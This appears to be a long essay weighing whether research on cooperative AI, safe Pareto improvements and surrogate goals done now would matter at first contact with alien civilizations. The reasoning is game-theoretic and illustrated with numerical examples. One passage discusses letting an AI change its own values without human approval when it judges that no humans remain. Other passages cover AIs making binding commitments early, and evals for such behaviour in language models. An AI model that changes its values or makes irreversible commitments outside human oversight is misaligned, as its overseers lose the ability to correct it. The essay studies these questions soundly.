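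It is also unclear who would be fighting. At the present density of galaxies, a region with 100,000 galaxies has a radius of about 230 million light-years, and one with 30 million has a radius of about 1.5 billion. Hanson and colleagues expect coordination over such distances to be difficult. A war at first contact would therefore probably begin as a border war between neighbouring outposts, and most of each civilization would learn of it long after it was over. That lowers the stakes of any single conflict, but if copies of the same AI run every outpost, they will make the same mistake all along the border.

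### Attack and defence

Even a civilization with something to gain from fighting needs a reasonable chance of winning. On Earth, military strategists generally think that defenders can win with fewer resources than attackers, usually attributing this to attackers' long supply lines. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), a game theory paper that is not about space, offers another explanation. War damages the territory, so the harder an attacker fights, the less there is to win. Any fixed cost of fighting that only the aggressor bears, such as the large cost of travel between stars, should also discourage aggression.

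The attacker has to bring its forces with it, while the defender can use a whole star's energy output and all the local matter. The 2024 colonization model uses Lanchester's equations, in which each army loses units at a rate proportional to the size of the enemy army times the enemy's effectiveness. An army's strength is therefore proportional to the effectiveness of its units and to the square of their number. An attacker that can land only a tenth as many units as the defender has needs each one to be 100 times as effective to match the defender's strength.

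High speed also makes an attacker's ships vulnerable. A one-gram grain of dust that hits a ship travelling at half the speed of light releases about 14 trillion joules, equal to roughly 3,300 tons of TNT. A defender could grind up an asteroid and scatter many such grains in the ship's path.

By the same arithmetic, though, a fast projectile would be devastating to a planet or anything else that can't dodge. A one-ton object at that speed would carry a million times as much energy as the grain. The target would also have little warning, since an object sent from 10 light-years away at 99% of lightspeed would arrive about 37 days after the light from its launch. So the defender's advantage is clearest in holding territory and weakest in protecting planets and other fixed targets there. A civilization spread over many star systems has little to fear from losing one planet, but a young civilization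 with only one could be wiped out.

The dark forest hypothesis holds that civilizations hide and destroy any others they detect. It rests on the case for attacking a young civilization first. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) compares game models of the hypothesis. In a model with only two players, a successful first strike ends the danger. If there may be others, the attacker also has to worry about witnesses, who might be more advanced and might decide that the attacker is the next threat. *MAD with Aliens?* adds that no attack is sure to succeed completely, and that a civilization with no retaliation to fear has little need to destroy anyone.

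These arguments concern civilizations that fight for safety. Expanding civilizations also want territory, and they can't hide, because their frontiers are visible by definition in Hanson's model. Having neighbours on several sides could still restrain them, since a civilization that seizes space from one neighbour by force shows the others what to expect, although the news may take hundreds of millions of years to reach them.

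If holding territory is much easier than taking it, two expanding civilizations will probably settle for the border where they happen to meet, so *f* is low for wars of conquest. But a civilization that wants to extort its neighbour by torturing simulated minds can do so deep in its own space, where the neighbour's defences are useless. Strong defences may even make extortion safer, since the victim can't invade to stop it. For a suffering-focused donor, the military balance therefore matters less than whether the threatener can prove from a distance that it will carry out the threat, or has carried it out. The difficulty of verification is an obstacle to peace treaties, but it helps here because a threat that nobody can check is easier to ignore.

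There may also be weapons that no one can defend against. Hanson and colleagues mention that a civilization might trigger vacuum decay, a speculative event that would spread at the speed of light and in effect destroy the universe. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but if it is, it would favour whichever civilization could most convincingly threaten to use it, regardless of where the borders were.

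These considerations suggest that *f* is well below one half for conquest and very uncertain for extortion. The 0.1 in the earlier example is not unreasonable, but it is a guess.

### What astronomers could find

Some observations would change *m* much more than others. Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much each kind of failure to detect aliens should raise the chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

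| Observation | Chance that we are alone |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| No civilization around 1,000 sampled stars | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 42% |
| No galaxy, among 100,000, whose inhabitants use most of its starlight | 54% |
| No civilization has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 85% |

Listening to more nearby stars and hearing nothing would thus teach us little. Surveys of distant galaxies are more informative, though they would miss quiet expansion. A good search of the Moon for alien artifacts, which some scientists have proposed, would also be more informative. The 85% figure depends on the assumption that we would have noticed a settlement.

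Evidence about the origin of life could move the estimate further still, in the other direction. The chance that we are alone is high because life might begin on almost no planets. If biologists found that life had started independently twice in the solar system, the most pessimistic estimates of how often life begins would become very hard to believe. Sandberg and colleagues also conclude that the main obstacle probably lies in our past, but they note that this would change if the uncertainty about past steps shrank below about seven orders of magnitude. That would lower *m* for a different reason, since the obstacle might then lie between us and the stars.

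Signs of life on planets around small stars would make our early date more puzzling and so strengthen the case for a deadline. This evidence would matter most to people who use SSA, because their answer depends on whether such planets are habitable.

The most direct evidence would come from observing alien regions. If expanding civilizations change their space only slightly, Hanson and colleagues predict that the sky contains many long circular arcs, where changed regions border on unchanged ones. Finding such arcs would show that neighbours exist and probably that they expand more slowly than the empty sky had suggested. It could also produce the first real evidence about *f*. Where two regions had already met, astronomers could compare their border with the one expected if both civilizations had stopped where they met. A region that bulged far into its neighbour's space would suggest that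 one of them had not stopped.

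## Whether work done now would still matter at first contact

In models of expanding civilizations, first contact is hundreds of millions of years away. By then, whoever bargains for Earth will have had hundreds of times as long as our species has existed to study cooperation, and will probably be far more intelligent than we are, so we could leave the problem to them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives reasons for not leaving bargaining research to future AI assistants, such as the danger that competition will rush developers. These reasons concern the coming decades, so they don't resolve this objection. A civilization with millions of years to prepare would not face that time pressure. Anyone who cites first contact as a reason to do the research now needs a separate reason to think that our successors would fail without our help.

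### How little early research adds

If people work out how to avoid incompatible demands 50 years before an AI would have, and first contact comes 500 million years later, the head start makes no difference at first contact. The work would matter then only if our successors would otherwise never find the solution, or would find it but be unable to use it.

The earlier comparison of two projects assumed that one meeting in ten would lead to a conflict that an agreement could have avoided. If successors with so much time to think would stumble into such a conflict in only one meeting in 1,000, the added value of the work on incompatible demands falls from 7 points to 0.07, and the work on collusion leads by 10.01 to 6.07. The stakes would have to be about 67 times higher for the work on incompatible demands to regain the lead.

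Successors don't need to share human values to want a solution, since war is bad for almost any long-term goal.

### Options that early decisions could close

Supporters of early work reply that successors may know the solution but be unable to use it because of something people or earlier AIs did. The two successors that each demanded 60 were in this position.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out the Center's 2026 plan for studying such mistakes. It covers safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to bargaining that benefit every party. DiGiovanni concedes that "SPIs will likely be used by default", but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because hasty early decisions could rule them out. If conflicts between powerful AIs would be disastrous enough, even slightly increasing the chance of avoiding them is valuable.

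In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers strictly prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval, because they worry about AI systems drifting away from human intentions. Later, a war between AIs kills all humans. The surviving AI would benefit from a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from its original goals. But adding a goal is a change of values, and nobody is left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests that the developers could have avoided this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals when it cannot consult humans.

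The exception seems minor, but it would let the AI judge for itself whether anyone was left to consult, and a safety team might reasonably object to that. The prohibition may also do less damage than the example suggests. DiGiovanni notes elsewhere that an AI can get the effect of a surrogate goal without broadly changing its preferences, by responding to a harmless kind of threat as it would to a real one. Whether the prohibition rules that out depends on how the developers wrote it and what the AI learned from it.

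The example also assumes that humanity is already dead. Many people won't care much how an AI that outlived us fares against aliens, but a suffering-focused donor might, because a threat the aliens carried out could still cause enormous suffering.

Even if an SPI remains possible, developers could remove the incentive to use it by making early decisions in the wrong order. Suppose an AI settles how much it will demand before it adopts a surrogate goal. When it sets its demands, it expects any threats to target something it doesn't yet care about, so it sees little risk in demanding a lot. Other parties may foresee this and refuse to redirect their threats. If the AI adopts the surrogate goal first, it has something to lose when it sets its demands.

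It's doubtful whether this second mistake would matter at first contact. Aliens could hold it against Earth's AI only if they could find out what happened on Earth hundreds of millions of years earlier. An AI that had done everything in the right order would have just as much trouble proving that.

Deliberate agreements could also limit later choices. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which will dominate, with AI helping to enforce it. Such a deal could prevent a war on Earth. But if it guaranteed each side a fixed share of space, their AIs might not be free to give up territory to aliens unless the drafters had allowed for it.

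### When technical work makes a difference

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives two necessary conditions for such research to add anything to work on alignment and on making AI more capable. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities like those of humans.

Clifton and colleagues give two conditions for technical work on AGI conflict to make a difference. The first is that AGIs won't always avoid conflicts that are harmful by human standards. This could be because AGIs that are able to start such conflicts aren't necessarily able to avoid them, or because some AGIs don't consider the conflicts harmful. The second is that alignment isn't enough to prevent conflicts that the AI systems' overseers would reject on reflection, or that conflict can be made less likely even when alignment fails.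 Their examples include war between civilizations, but most of their reasoning concerns AI systems on Earth.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* explains why very capable systems might still fail to avoid conflict. Two AGIs could let each other inspect copies of themselves until both understood what the other had committed to, but building inspectable systems may take time that an AGI in a close race with rivals can't spare. AI systems may also become able to start destructive wars before they can redesign themselves or anticipate how conflicts begin. Finally, there may be limits on what computation can reveal, since the only way to learn how willing a complex civilization is to fight may be to run computationally demanding simulations of it in many situations.

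The race and the lack of ability should end long before first contact. The limits on computation could remain, and Clifton's example of them is an encounter between civilizations in the far future. But it's hard to see what research today could do about these limits. So the failures that people can most easily prevent come early, and they matter at first contact only if their effects last that long.

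Incompatible commitments are a partial exception. Clifton points out that better ways of making and verifying commitments don't fully solve this problem, since agents must still make some commitments without knowing what others have committed to. Mature civilizations could also make incompatible commitments, and research on more cautious ways of committing could help them if they hadn't already done it themselves.

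Clifton doesn't expect today's researchers to solve bargaining. One hope is to give early aligned AI systems a good enough starting point that their own thinking improves matters instead of leading them into a catastrophic commitment. This is a good answer to the deferral objection, though it concedes that most of bargaining theory can be left to AI successors. It supports doing research now on which early mistakes would be irreversible.

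The second condition can also hold when alignment fails. Clifton and colleagues suggest that changes to an AI's training could make it less spiteful or less risk-seeking, even if its developers failed to give it the goals they wanted. These changes might last longer than an improved bargaining strategy, because an AI has reason to pass its goals on to its successors.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that even a capable AI with plenty of time may have a reason to bind itself early. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever giving in is the better option, unless it worries enough about its reputation. It also makes threats whenever it expects them to work. So whoever commits first can dictate terms to whoever commits later.

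An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, which makes such knowledge dangerous. The order in which agents learn and commit is therefore what matters, and it needn't match the order of events in time. All the agents would be better off if they thought longer before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. An AI may therefore make its most important commitments while it is much less wise than it will later be.

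One of Kokotajlo's examples closely resembles first contact. Two AGIs think about game theory and then alter themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When the AGIs meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

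For example, suppose two AIs must divide 100 star systems, both get nothing if they fight, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the systems in proportion to the most each AI could gain, which is 100 for the first and 50 for the second, so it gives them about 67 and 33. If the first AI uses Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second uses Nash, they demand 117 systems in total, and each thinks the other is demanding an unfair share.

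Conditional commitments may not prevent this. Each AI could demand 60% of a resource unless it found that the other had made an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni notes that an AI may fear that rivals would exploit its willingness to back down by demanding more, and so may keep its demand unconditional.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for other bad arguments too, and so couldn't hurt anyone. He hopes that's true but doesn't want to rely on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

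Early AI systems have an obvious reason to race rivals on Earth to make commitments first, but less reason to race aliens they have never seen. The more likely danger is that an AI adopts a general rule for dealing with its rivals, such as always punishing bullies, without an exception for aliens. If the rule is a binding commitment, the AI's successors may be unable to drop it even if they see the problem. If the race instead begins when two mature civilizations first see each other, commitments made on Earth today won't affect it, and today's research will help only if those civilizations still use it.

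### Careless and hostile successors

Early research may matter most in futures where the successors can't be relied on. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine a similar question about settling space. If humanity survives, wiser descendants can decide whether settlement is a good idea, so even people who doubt that it is have a reason to preserve humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this benefit option value.

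They think the option value of leaving the decision to our descendants is fairly small. Descendants would need good enough values and understanding of the consequences to decide better than we could, and enough coordination to stop any one group from settling space on its own. But most of the expected harm lies in futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, and leaving the decision to them doesn't help. In their model, the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, and option value adds only 0.07.

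Bargaining raises the same difficulty, since the successors we can most safely trust need our help least. Research done now may not help the others much either, because they may ignore it. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the research would still be available at first contact.

| Successors | Chance of such successors | Chance of avoidable conflict without research | Share of conflicts that research prevents | Conflicts prevented per 10,000 meetings |
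|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 1% | 50% | 30 |
| Careless | 30% | 20% | 10% | 60 |
| Hostile | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5 |

Most of the benefit of doing cooperative AI research now comes from cases where our successors are careless. Careful successors would use the research but rarely need it. Hostile ones would hardly ever use it, even though their need would be great.

The comparison with settlement is imperfect because an AI indifferent to our values has no reason to refrain from settling space for our sake, but does have a selfish reason to avoid wars that hurt it. DiGiovanni makes a related point that even a misaligned AI has no clear reason to sabotage research on SPIs, since they are meant to benefit everyone. Many indifferent successors would therefore behave like careful ones as long as war would harm them. A civilization that can settle whole galaxies seems unlikely to be careless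 about war, unless an old commitment prevents it from acting on what it knows.

The selfish reason to avoid a conflict disappears if the conflict is terrible by our standards but does little harm by the standards of those fighting it. For example, two AIs might not care about the suffering in Tomasik's simulated battles. Better bargaining would prevent such suffering only as a side effect of preventing the war. A suffering-focused donor who is mainly worried about this case should try to influence what AI systems care about.

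### If later centuries are just as dangerous

Preventing a bad commitment this century doesn't help at first contact if someone makes the same mistake next century. Thorstad studies this problem for human extinction in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same chance *r* of ending in extinction, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

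If the risk *r* is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. Halving the risk for this century alone raises the chance of surviving it from 0.8 to 0.9, which makes the future worth 4 × 0.9/0.8 = 4.5 centuries. If *r* is 2%, the future is worth 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk makes it worth 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases. In general, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, so even eliminating the risk is worth only one century. The gain doesn't depend on *r* because a higher risk leaves more room to improve the odds of surviving this century but also makes the future after it worth less, and these effects cancel.

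Reducing risk now can be extremely valuable if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20% per century at first and then drops to 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 160 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 3 if it lasts twenty, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

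The same arithmetic applies to commitments. If there is a 20% chance in each century of a dangerous period that some AI or government makes a disastrous and irreversible commitment, research that cuts this to 18% for the present century raises the chance of getting through the whole period without one.

| Length of dangerous period | Chance of getting through | Increase due to research |
|---|---|---|
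| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 percentage points |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 50 centuries | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 2.8 million |

Thorstad doubts that the danger of extinction will soon fall, because future technology will probably be more destructive than ours. The case that the danger from bad commitments will fall is stronger, since two of Clifton's reasons for expecting failure apply mainly to the early development of AGI. But the ability to make binding commitments will probably improve with time, and a civilization spread over many galaxies will have a vast number of outposts that could misuse that ability.

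Our civilization may also go extinct before first contact. Even if the risk of extinction is only 0.01% per century, the chance of surviving for 200 million years is about 1 in 10<sup>87</sup>. A civilization that spreads over many galaxies should have much better odds, since no ordinary disaster could reach all of it. Its odds might also improve if AI puts it under the control of one entity that can manage such risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for a single paper, but anyone who expects a stable, AI-led civilization to meet aliens has to answer them.

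### The chance of lasting

In the earlier formula for a project's added value, *l* is the chance that the project's influence lasts until first contact. Suppose there is a chance *h* each year that a revolution, a new generation of AI, a better idea or something else overwrites this influence. The chance that it lasts *T* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*hT*</sup> when *h* is small.

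*The Stern Review*, a British study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, calculates that at this rate humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The table applies the same calculation to the influence of work done now.

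| Yearly chance of being overwritten | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts 1 million years | Lasts 500 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 37% | 1 in 10<sup>217</sup> |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.999% | 99.9% | 61% |

In the earlier example, work on incompatible demands came first only if its influence had more than a 1 in 1,500 chance of lasting. If first contact is 500 million years away, the yearly chance of that influence being overwritten must be below about 1 in 68 million. A suffering-focused donor who set the stakes 100 times higher needed only a 1 in 150,000 chance of lasting, but this raises the yearly limit only to about 1 in 42 million. Higher stakes make little difference when the yearly risk is constant, because the chance of lasting falls exponentially with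 time.

Lock-in changes this because the yearly chance of being overwritten can fall. Suppose a project's influence has to survive 50 unstable years, with a 2% chance of being overwritten in each, which gives it a 36% chance of surviving them all. Suppose there is then a 1% chance that AI systems make it a lasting part of how a civilization works, after which the yearly chance of being overwritten is 1 in a billion. Once locked in, the influence has a 61% chance of lasting the remaining 500 million years. Multiplying the three chances gives about 1 in 450, which is enough to put the work on incompatible demands first. If the yearly chance after lock-in is 1 in 100 million, the result is about 1 in 41,000, which is enough to put that work first only for the suffering-focused donor.

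Uncertainty about the yearly chance has a similar effect. Suppose you think there's a 99% chance that it is 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance that it is 1 in a billion. The correct way to find the chance of lasting 500 million years is to work it out for each case and then average the results. This gives about 0.6%, nearly all of it from the case you think is unlikely. Averaging the two yearly chances first would wrongly give a chance of practically zero.

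The same pattern appears in the philosopher Christian Tarsney's work on whether attempts to influence the far future can succeed. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of this work compares spending $1 million on public health in developing countries, which gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life on average, with spending it on research to prevent a catastrophic pandemic. Later events may cancel the benefits of the research. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* concludes that the case for trying to influence the far future mostly survives this problem. But Tarsney warns that very small chances of astronomical benefits may account for much of the expected value, so the worry about fanaticism remains.

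Nobody can measure the 1% chance of lasting lock-in, and historical evidence is of little use. No human institution has lasted more than a few thousand years, which is too short a record to tell whether the yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. AI systems could be more durable than institutions, since they can copy themselves exactly and check the copies for errors.

Exact copying preserves only what the successors want to keep or cannot change. They would want to keep their goals, but they would replace a theory of bargaining from the 2020s with a better one. They would also replace a bad policy, unless their predecessors had made it binding. Research done now is therefore most likely to have a lasting effect if it influences the goals of AI systems or stops someone from making a bad policy permanent.

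## Which research the first-contact argument would favour

If early research matters at first contact mainly by shaping the goals of AI systems or preventing irreversible mistakes, the argument plausibly favours work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which leave every party to a bargain better off. Some SPIs give an AI an extra goal, and a hasty commitment could permanently rule out others. But most of the theory concerns parties that can examine each other closely, and two civilizations meeting in space may be unable to do that.

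### A war that nobody fights

An ordinary compromise is hard to reach when people disagree about what would happen without it. In a game of Chicken, tossing a coin to decide who swerves is better than a crash. But a driver who is sure the other will swerve gains nothing from the toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if both drivers are sure of this, no deal of this kind looks good to both. Asking them what they expect doesn't help, since each gains by claiming to be sure.

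Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for improvements that don't depend on such predictions. In their story, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission it trusts to bargain well. Each commission can demand the desert or give it up, with or without raising an army. An army is always worth raising, because a country that has one can invade a neighbour that doesn't. So both commissions will raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, there is a devastating war.

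Even without knowing what the commissions will demand, each parliament can tell its commission to raise no army and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were as bad as the war, but only on condition that the other parliament does the same. The commissions then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should demand the desert exactly when they would have demanded it with armies. If both do, two unarmed leaders arrive in the desert and nobody dies.

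This assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

Similarly, the two AIs dividing 100 units, which ended up with 20 each if both successors demanded 60, could agree beforehand to simulate the war and honour the result instead of fighting. If they are equally strong and the simulation uses up 2 units, each gets 49 on average.

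| What the successors do | Payoffs to A and B with a real war | Payoffs to A and B with a simulated war |
|---|---|---|
| Both are flexible | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Only A's demands 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| Only B's demands 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| Both demand 60 | 20, 20 | 49, 49 |

Neither AI does worse in any row, and both do much better in the last. If each successor still demands 60 a third of the time, the average payoff rises from 46.7 to 49.9. The AIs don't have to agree on what is fair or how likely a clash is, but their successors must keep bargaining as if a clash would leave them with 20.

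### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an SPI for threats. In the earlier example, a civilization demanded resources worth 30 and threatened to cause suffering that its target would count as a loss of 100. Suppose the target builds its AI to care slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as the carving of a particular symbol into a moon, than about preventing that suffering. The other civilization can then demand the same 30 by threatening to carve the symbol, which takes fewer resources than torture. If the target refuses and the other civilization carries out its threat, nobody suffers.

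The target must be as willing to give in to the carving threat as it was to the original. If it gives in less often, the threatener will go back to threatening torture, and if it gives in more often, it invites more threats. The threatener may also doubt that the target really minds about the carving. DiGiovanni suggests compensating the threatener for that risk. For example, the target could respond to a carving that leaves the threatener 5 units worse off as it would to a real threat that leaves it 10 units worse off.

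Surrogate goals don't prevent extortion, because the target still loses the 30 as often as before. They mainly appeal to people who care more about the suffering when bargaining fails than about who gets the resources.

Other SPIs make a fight less destructive without preventing it. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while its rival demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep these demands but agree that, if neither gives way, they will fight for control without the device.

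### Reasons to refuse

Everybody gains from an SPI if the demands stay the same, but an AI that expects a clash to do little damage may demand more. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study parties that act through computer programs able to read each other's code in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each program works out what the two original strategies would lead to. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow the original strategies. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party can count on at least the worst payoff it could get from any deal that wastes nothing.

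In the example with two AIs, that payoff is 40, the share an AI gets by giving in to a demand for 60. But if a clash leaves an AI no worse off than giving in would, it risks nothing by demanding 60. If both AIs always demand 60 and the fallback gives each exactly 40, each gets 40 every time, which is less than the 46.7 they averaged when clashes ended in war.

DiGiovanni's proposed safeguard is participation independence, which means that an AI makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart agrees to the SPI. Agreeing then doesn't weaken the counterpart's bargaining position. A second candidate, foreknowledge independence, requires the AI to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. An AI that demands 60 from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it known that no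 SPI would protect it. Researchers haven't settled whether AIs need to meet the second condition.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld try to remove the temptation itself by changing the real payoffs while keeping the structure of the game. The two AIs can't do this with their own resources. In three of the four outcomes they already share all 100 units, so one can gain only if the other loses. Those payoffs of 40, 50 and 60 therefore have to stay the same, and any rescaling that leaves them unchanged also leaves the payoff of 20 in the fourth outcome unchanged.

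An outside party could make it possible. Suppose an outsider pays the AIs 4 units in total, and in return the AIs agree that if both successors demand 60, they will pay the outsider 48 and share the rest instead of fighting. Two flexible successors then get 52 each. If only one demands 60, it still gets 60 and the other gets 44. If both do, each gets 28. Every payoff is four fifths of the old one plus 12, so demanding 60 is still better only when the chance that the other side does the same is below one third. The outsider expects a profit if it thinks the chance that both will demand 60 is above one in twelve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that an SPI using such contracts exists in nearly every game in which the parties' total payoff can vary.

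An AI may also fear that other parties will refuse the SPI and see its own willingness as weakness. The proofs by DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each party is certain this won't happen. They reason that an AI can withhold its offer from anyone who bargains harder against users of SPIs, so doing so would gain nothing. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this argument is weaker if a rival looks only at whether the AI uses SPIs and ignores the details of its offer.

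An AI can benefit on average from offering an SPI without being certain that its rival will accept it. In the example, an AI that offers a fallback of 40 gains 20 in the one case in nine where both demand 60, or 2.2 on average. If its offer instead makes a rival refuse the SPI and demand 60 every time, the AI's average falls from 46.7 to 33.3. The offer is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting such a rival is below one in seven.

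The parties may also want different SPIs. In a variant of the desert story, an unarmed clash could lead to Aliceland peacefully annexing the desert, which Aliceland would prefer and Bobbesia would not. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a party can accept whichever SPI the other side proposes, since even the less attractive one is better than war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each party propose a whole set of acceptable outcomes. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting, and each insists on its own principal's favourite time. If both also list a third time that neither principal likes much, the meeting goes ahead. The two sides still need the same rule for choosing among the outcomes both accept, but neither has a reason to prefer one rule to another.

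The Center on Long-Term Risk identifies another obstacle to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An AI may refuse a less destructive form of war to signal aggressiveness, because accepting would make it look reluctant to fight.

### Strangers at a distance

Verification is the hardest of these requirements to meet at first contact. A civilization can send a copy of its AI's code across light-years, but the receiver can't check that the sender runs it. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that programs reading each other's code are an idealization even on Earth. Their method also requires each side to know how the other would have behaved in situations that never arose.

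*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies SPIs built on commitments that others can verify only after the fact. An example would be a promise to dismantle a fleet, if neighbours could later see whether the fleet was gone. This might work between outposts on either side of a border. It would fail for a fleet 100 million light-years behind the border, because the neighbours would have to wait 100 million years to learn that the other side had broken its promise.

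A simulated war also needs accurate information about each side's strength, and a weak side has reason to exaggerate its own. The loser then has to hand over territory it might have kept by fighting. A lottery is simpler, but both sides have to agree on the odds. A suffering-focused donor may prefer the lottery anyway, because a detailed simulation of a war could contain minds that suffer.

Contracts with an outsider would need a third civilization that both sides could trust to pay. If this insurer collected 48 units when the two sides clashed, it would also have a reason to provoke a clash.

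Surrogate goals fit first contact better because only the target has to change itself. The threatener only has to believe that the target minds the carving as much as the torture. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether checking that an AI has adopted a new goal could replace checking everything it would have done otherwise. That would be convenient on Earth, but surrogate goals may be useless at first contact without it, so the first-contact argument makes this question more important.

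Parties with no shared history have trouble choosing among several SPIs. Humans often settle such questions by picking whatever looks customary or symmetrical, but aliens may notice different symmetries. But the assumption that parties play similar games in similar ways may be more reasonable for strangers, because they have no memories of past conflict with each other. Two countries that have fought over a desert before may attach a meaning to real armies that no instruction can transfer to unarmed leaders.

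An AI developer can at least test a rival's product, but nobody can sample aliens to estimate whether fewer than one in seven would exploit an offer. Aliens may also make decisions in ways that SPI researchers haven't considered. For example, a surrogate goal is unnecessary against an alien AI that refuses on principle to issue threats, and it won't work against one that threatens out of spite, because that AI won't switch to a harmless target. DiGiovanni lists the effect of an AI's decision theory on its use of SPIs as an open question. He also suggests that attitudes of this kind may not be self-correcting, so those of early AI systems could influence much later ones.

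### Which projects move

SPI researchers are already testing language models. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes tests meant to find clear mistakes in how models handle SPIs, such as endorsing a commitment that would rule out an SPI, or making a high-stakes decision without looking for alternatives despite having enough time. The tests are meant to progress from conversations to negotiations between agents, and then to simulated diplomacy and crises. *Summer Update 2026* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) reports a first round of these tests and a benchmark in development.

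DiGiovanni expects clear failures to appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and doesn't know how much we can learn about later models from today's. The tests could still affect first contact if they lead a company to stop its AI from making irreversible commitments too readily.

Ordinary negotiation tests are less relevant to first contact. Liang and Xu's measurements of how long agents haggled over a supply contract were useful to companies that might deploy such agents soon, but a civilization that has spread across galaxies will presumably already know how to negotiate. Infrastructure for AI agents, such as identity checks, reputation systems and enforceable contracts, would also help little between civilizations without shared records or courts.

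Market design studies the rules of auctions and other exchanges, and it usually assumes an organizer who can set them. But it shares some theory with SPIs, because one set of rules can often lead to several stable outcomes. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows how, in some cases, to tell that one set of rules is better than another without predicting which outcome will occur. A funder could therefore pay for part of SPI theory because it helps with markets on Earth.

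The table shows how much value first contact would add to each kind of project. A project rises in priority only if this added value exceeds its shortfall in near-term value.

| Project | Added value at first contact | Likely effect on its rank |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing commitments that rule out SPIs | High, because such a mistake could last | Rises |
| Surrogate goals that strangers can check | High, because only one side has to adopt them | Rises |
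| Reducing spite in AI systems | High, because successors tend to keep goals | Rises |
| Inspecting an AI's commitments | Some, mainly between neighbouring outposts | Stays put |
| General theory of bargaining | Some, but successors can work it out | Stays put |
| Tests of ordinary negotiation | Little | Falls |
| Identity and reputation systems for agents | Little | Falls |
| Market design | Little | Falls |

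A project falls in this table only because others overtake it, and it remains just as useful on Earth. How much the ranking changes also depends on the funder's existing priorities. DiGiovanni already justifies work on SPIs by the danger of war between AI systems on Earth, and a funder who finds that convincing may already rank these projects at the top. The first-contact argument would change the ranking more for a funder who mainly cares about networks of commercial agents.

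### Influence without a meeting

Acausal interaction, in which agents that cannot affect each other still take each other's decisions into account, could be a reason to do some of the same research even if no two civilizations ever meet. Suppose two copies of an AI play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma in separate, sealed rooms. Each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3.

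An AI that counts only what its choice causes will defect, because the other copy's choice doesn't depend on its own and defecting always reduces its loss by 1. But the copies reason alike, so if one cooperates, the other probably does too. Let *c* be the chance that they choose the same thing. An AI that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's expects to lose 3 − 2*c* if it cooperates and 2*c* if it defects. Cooperating is therefore better if *c* is above three quarters.

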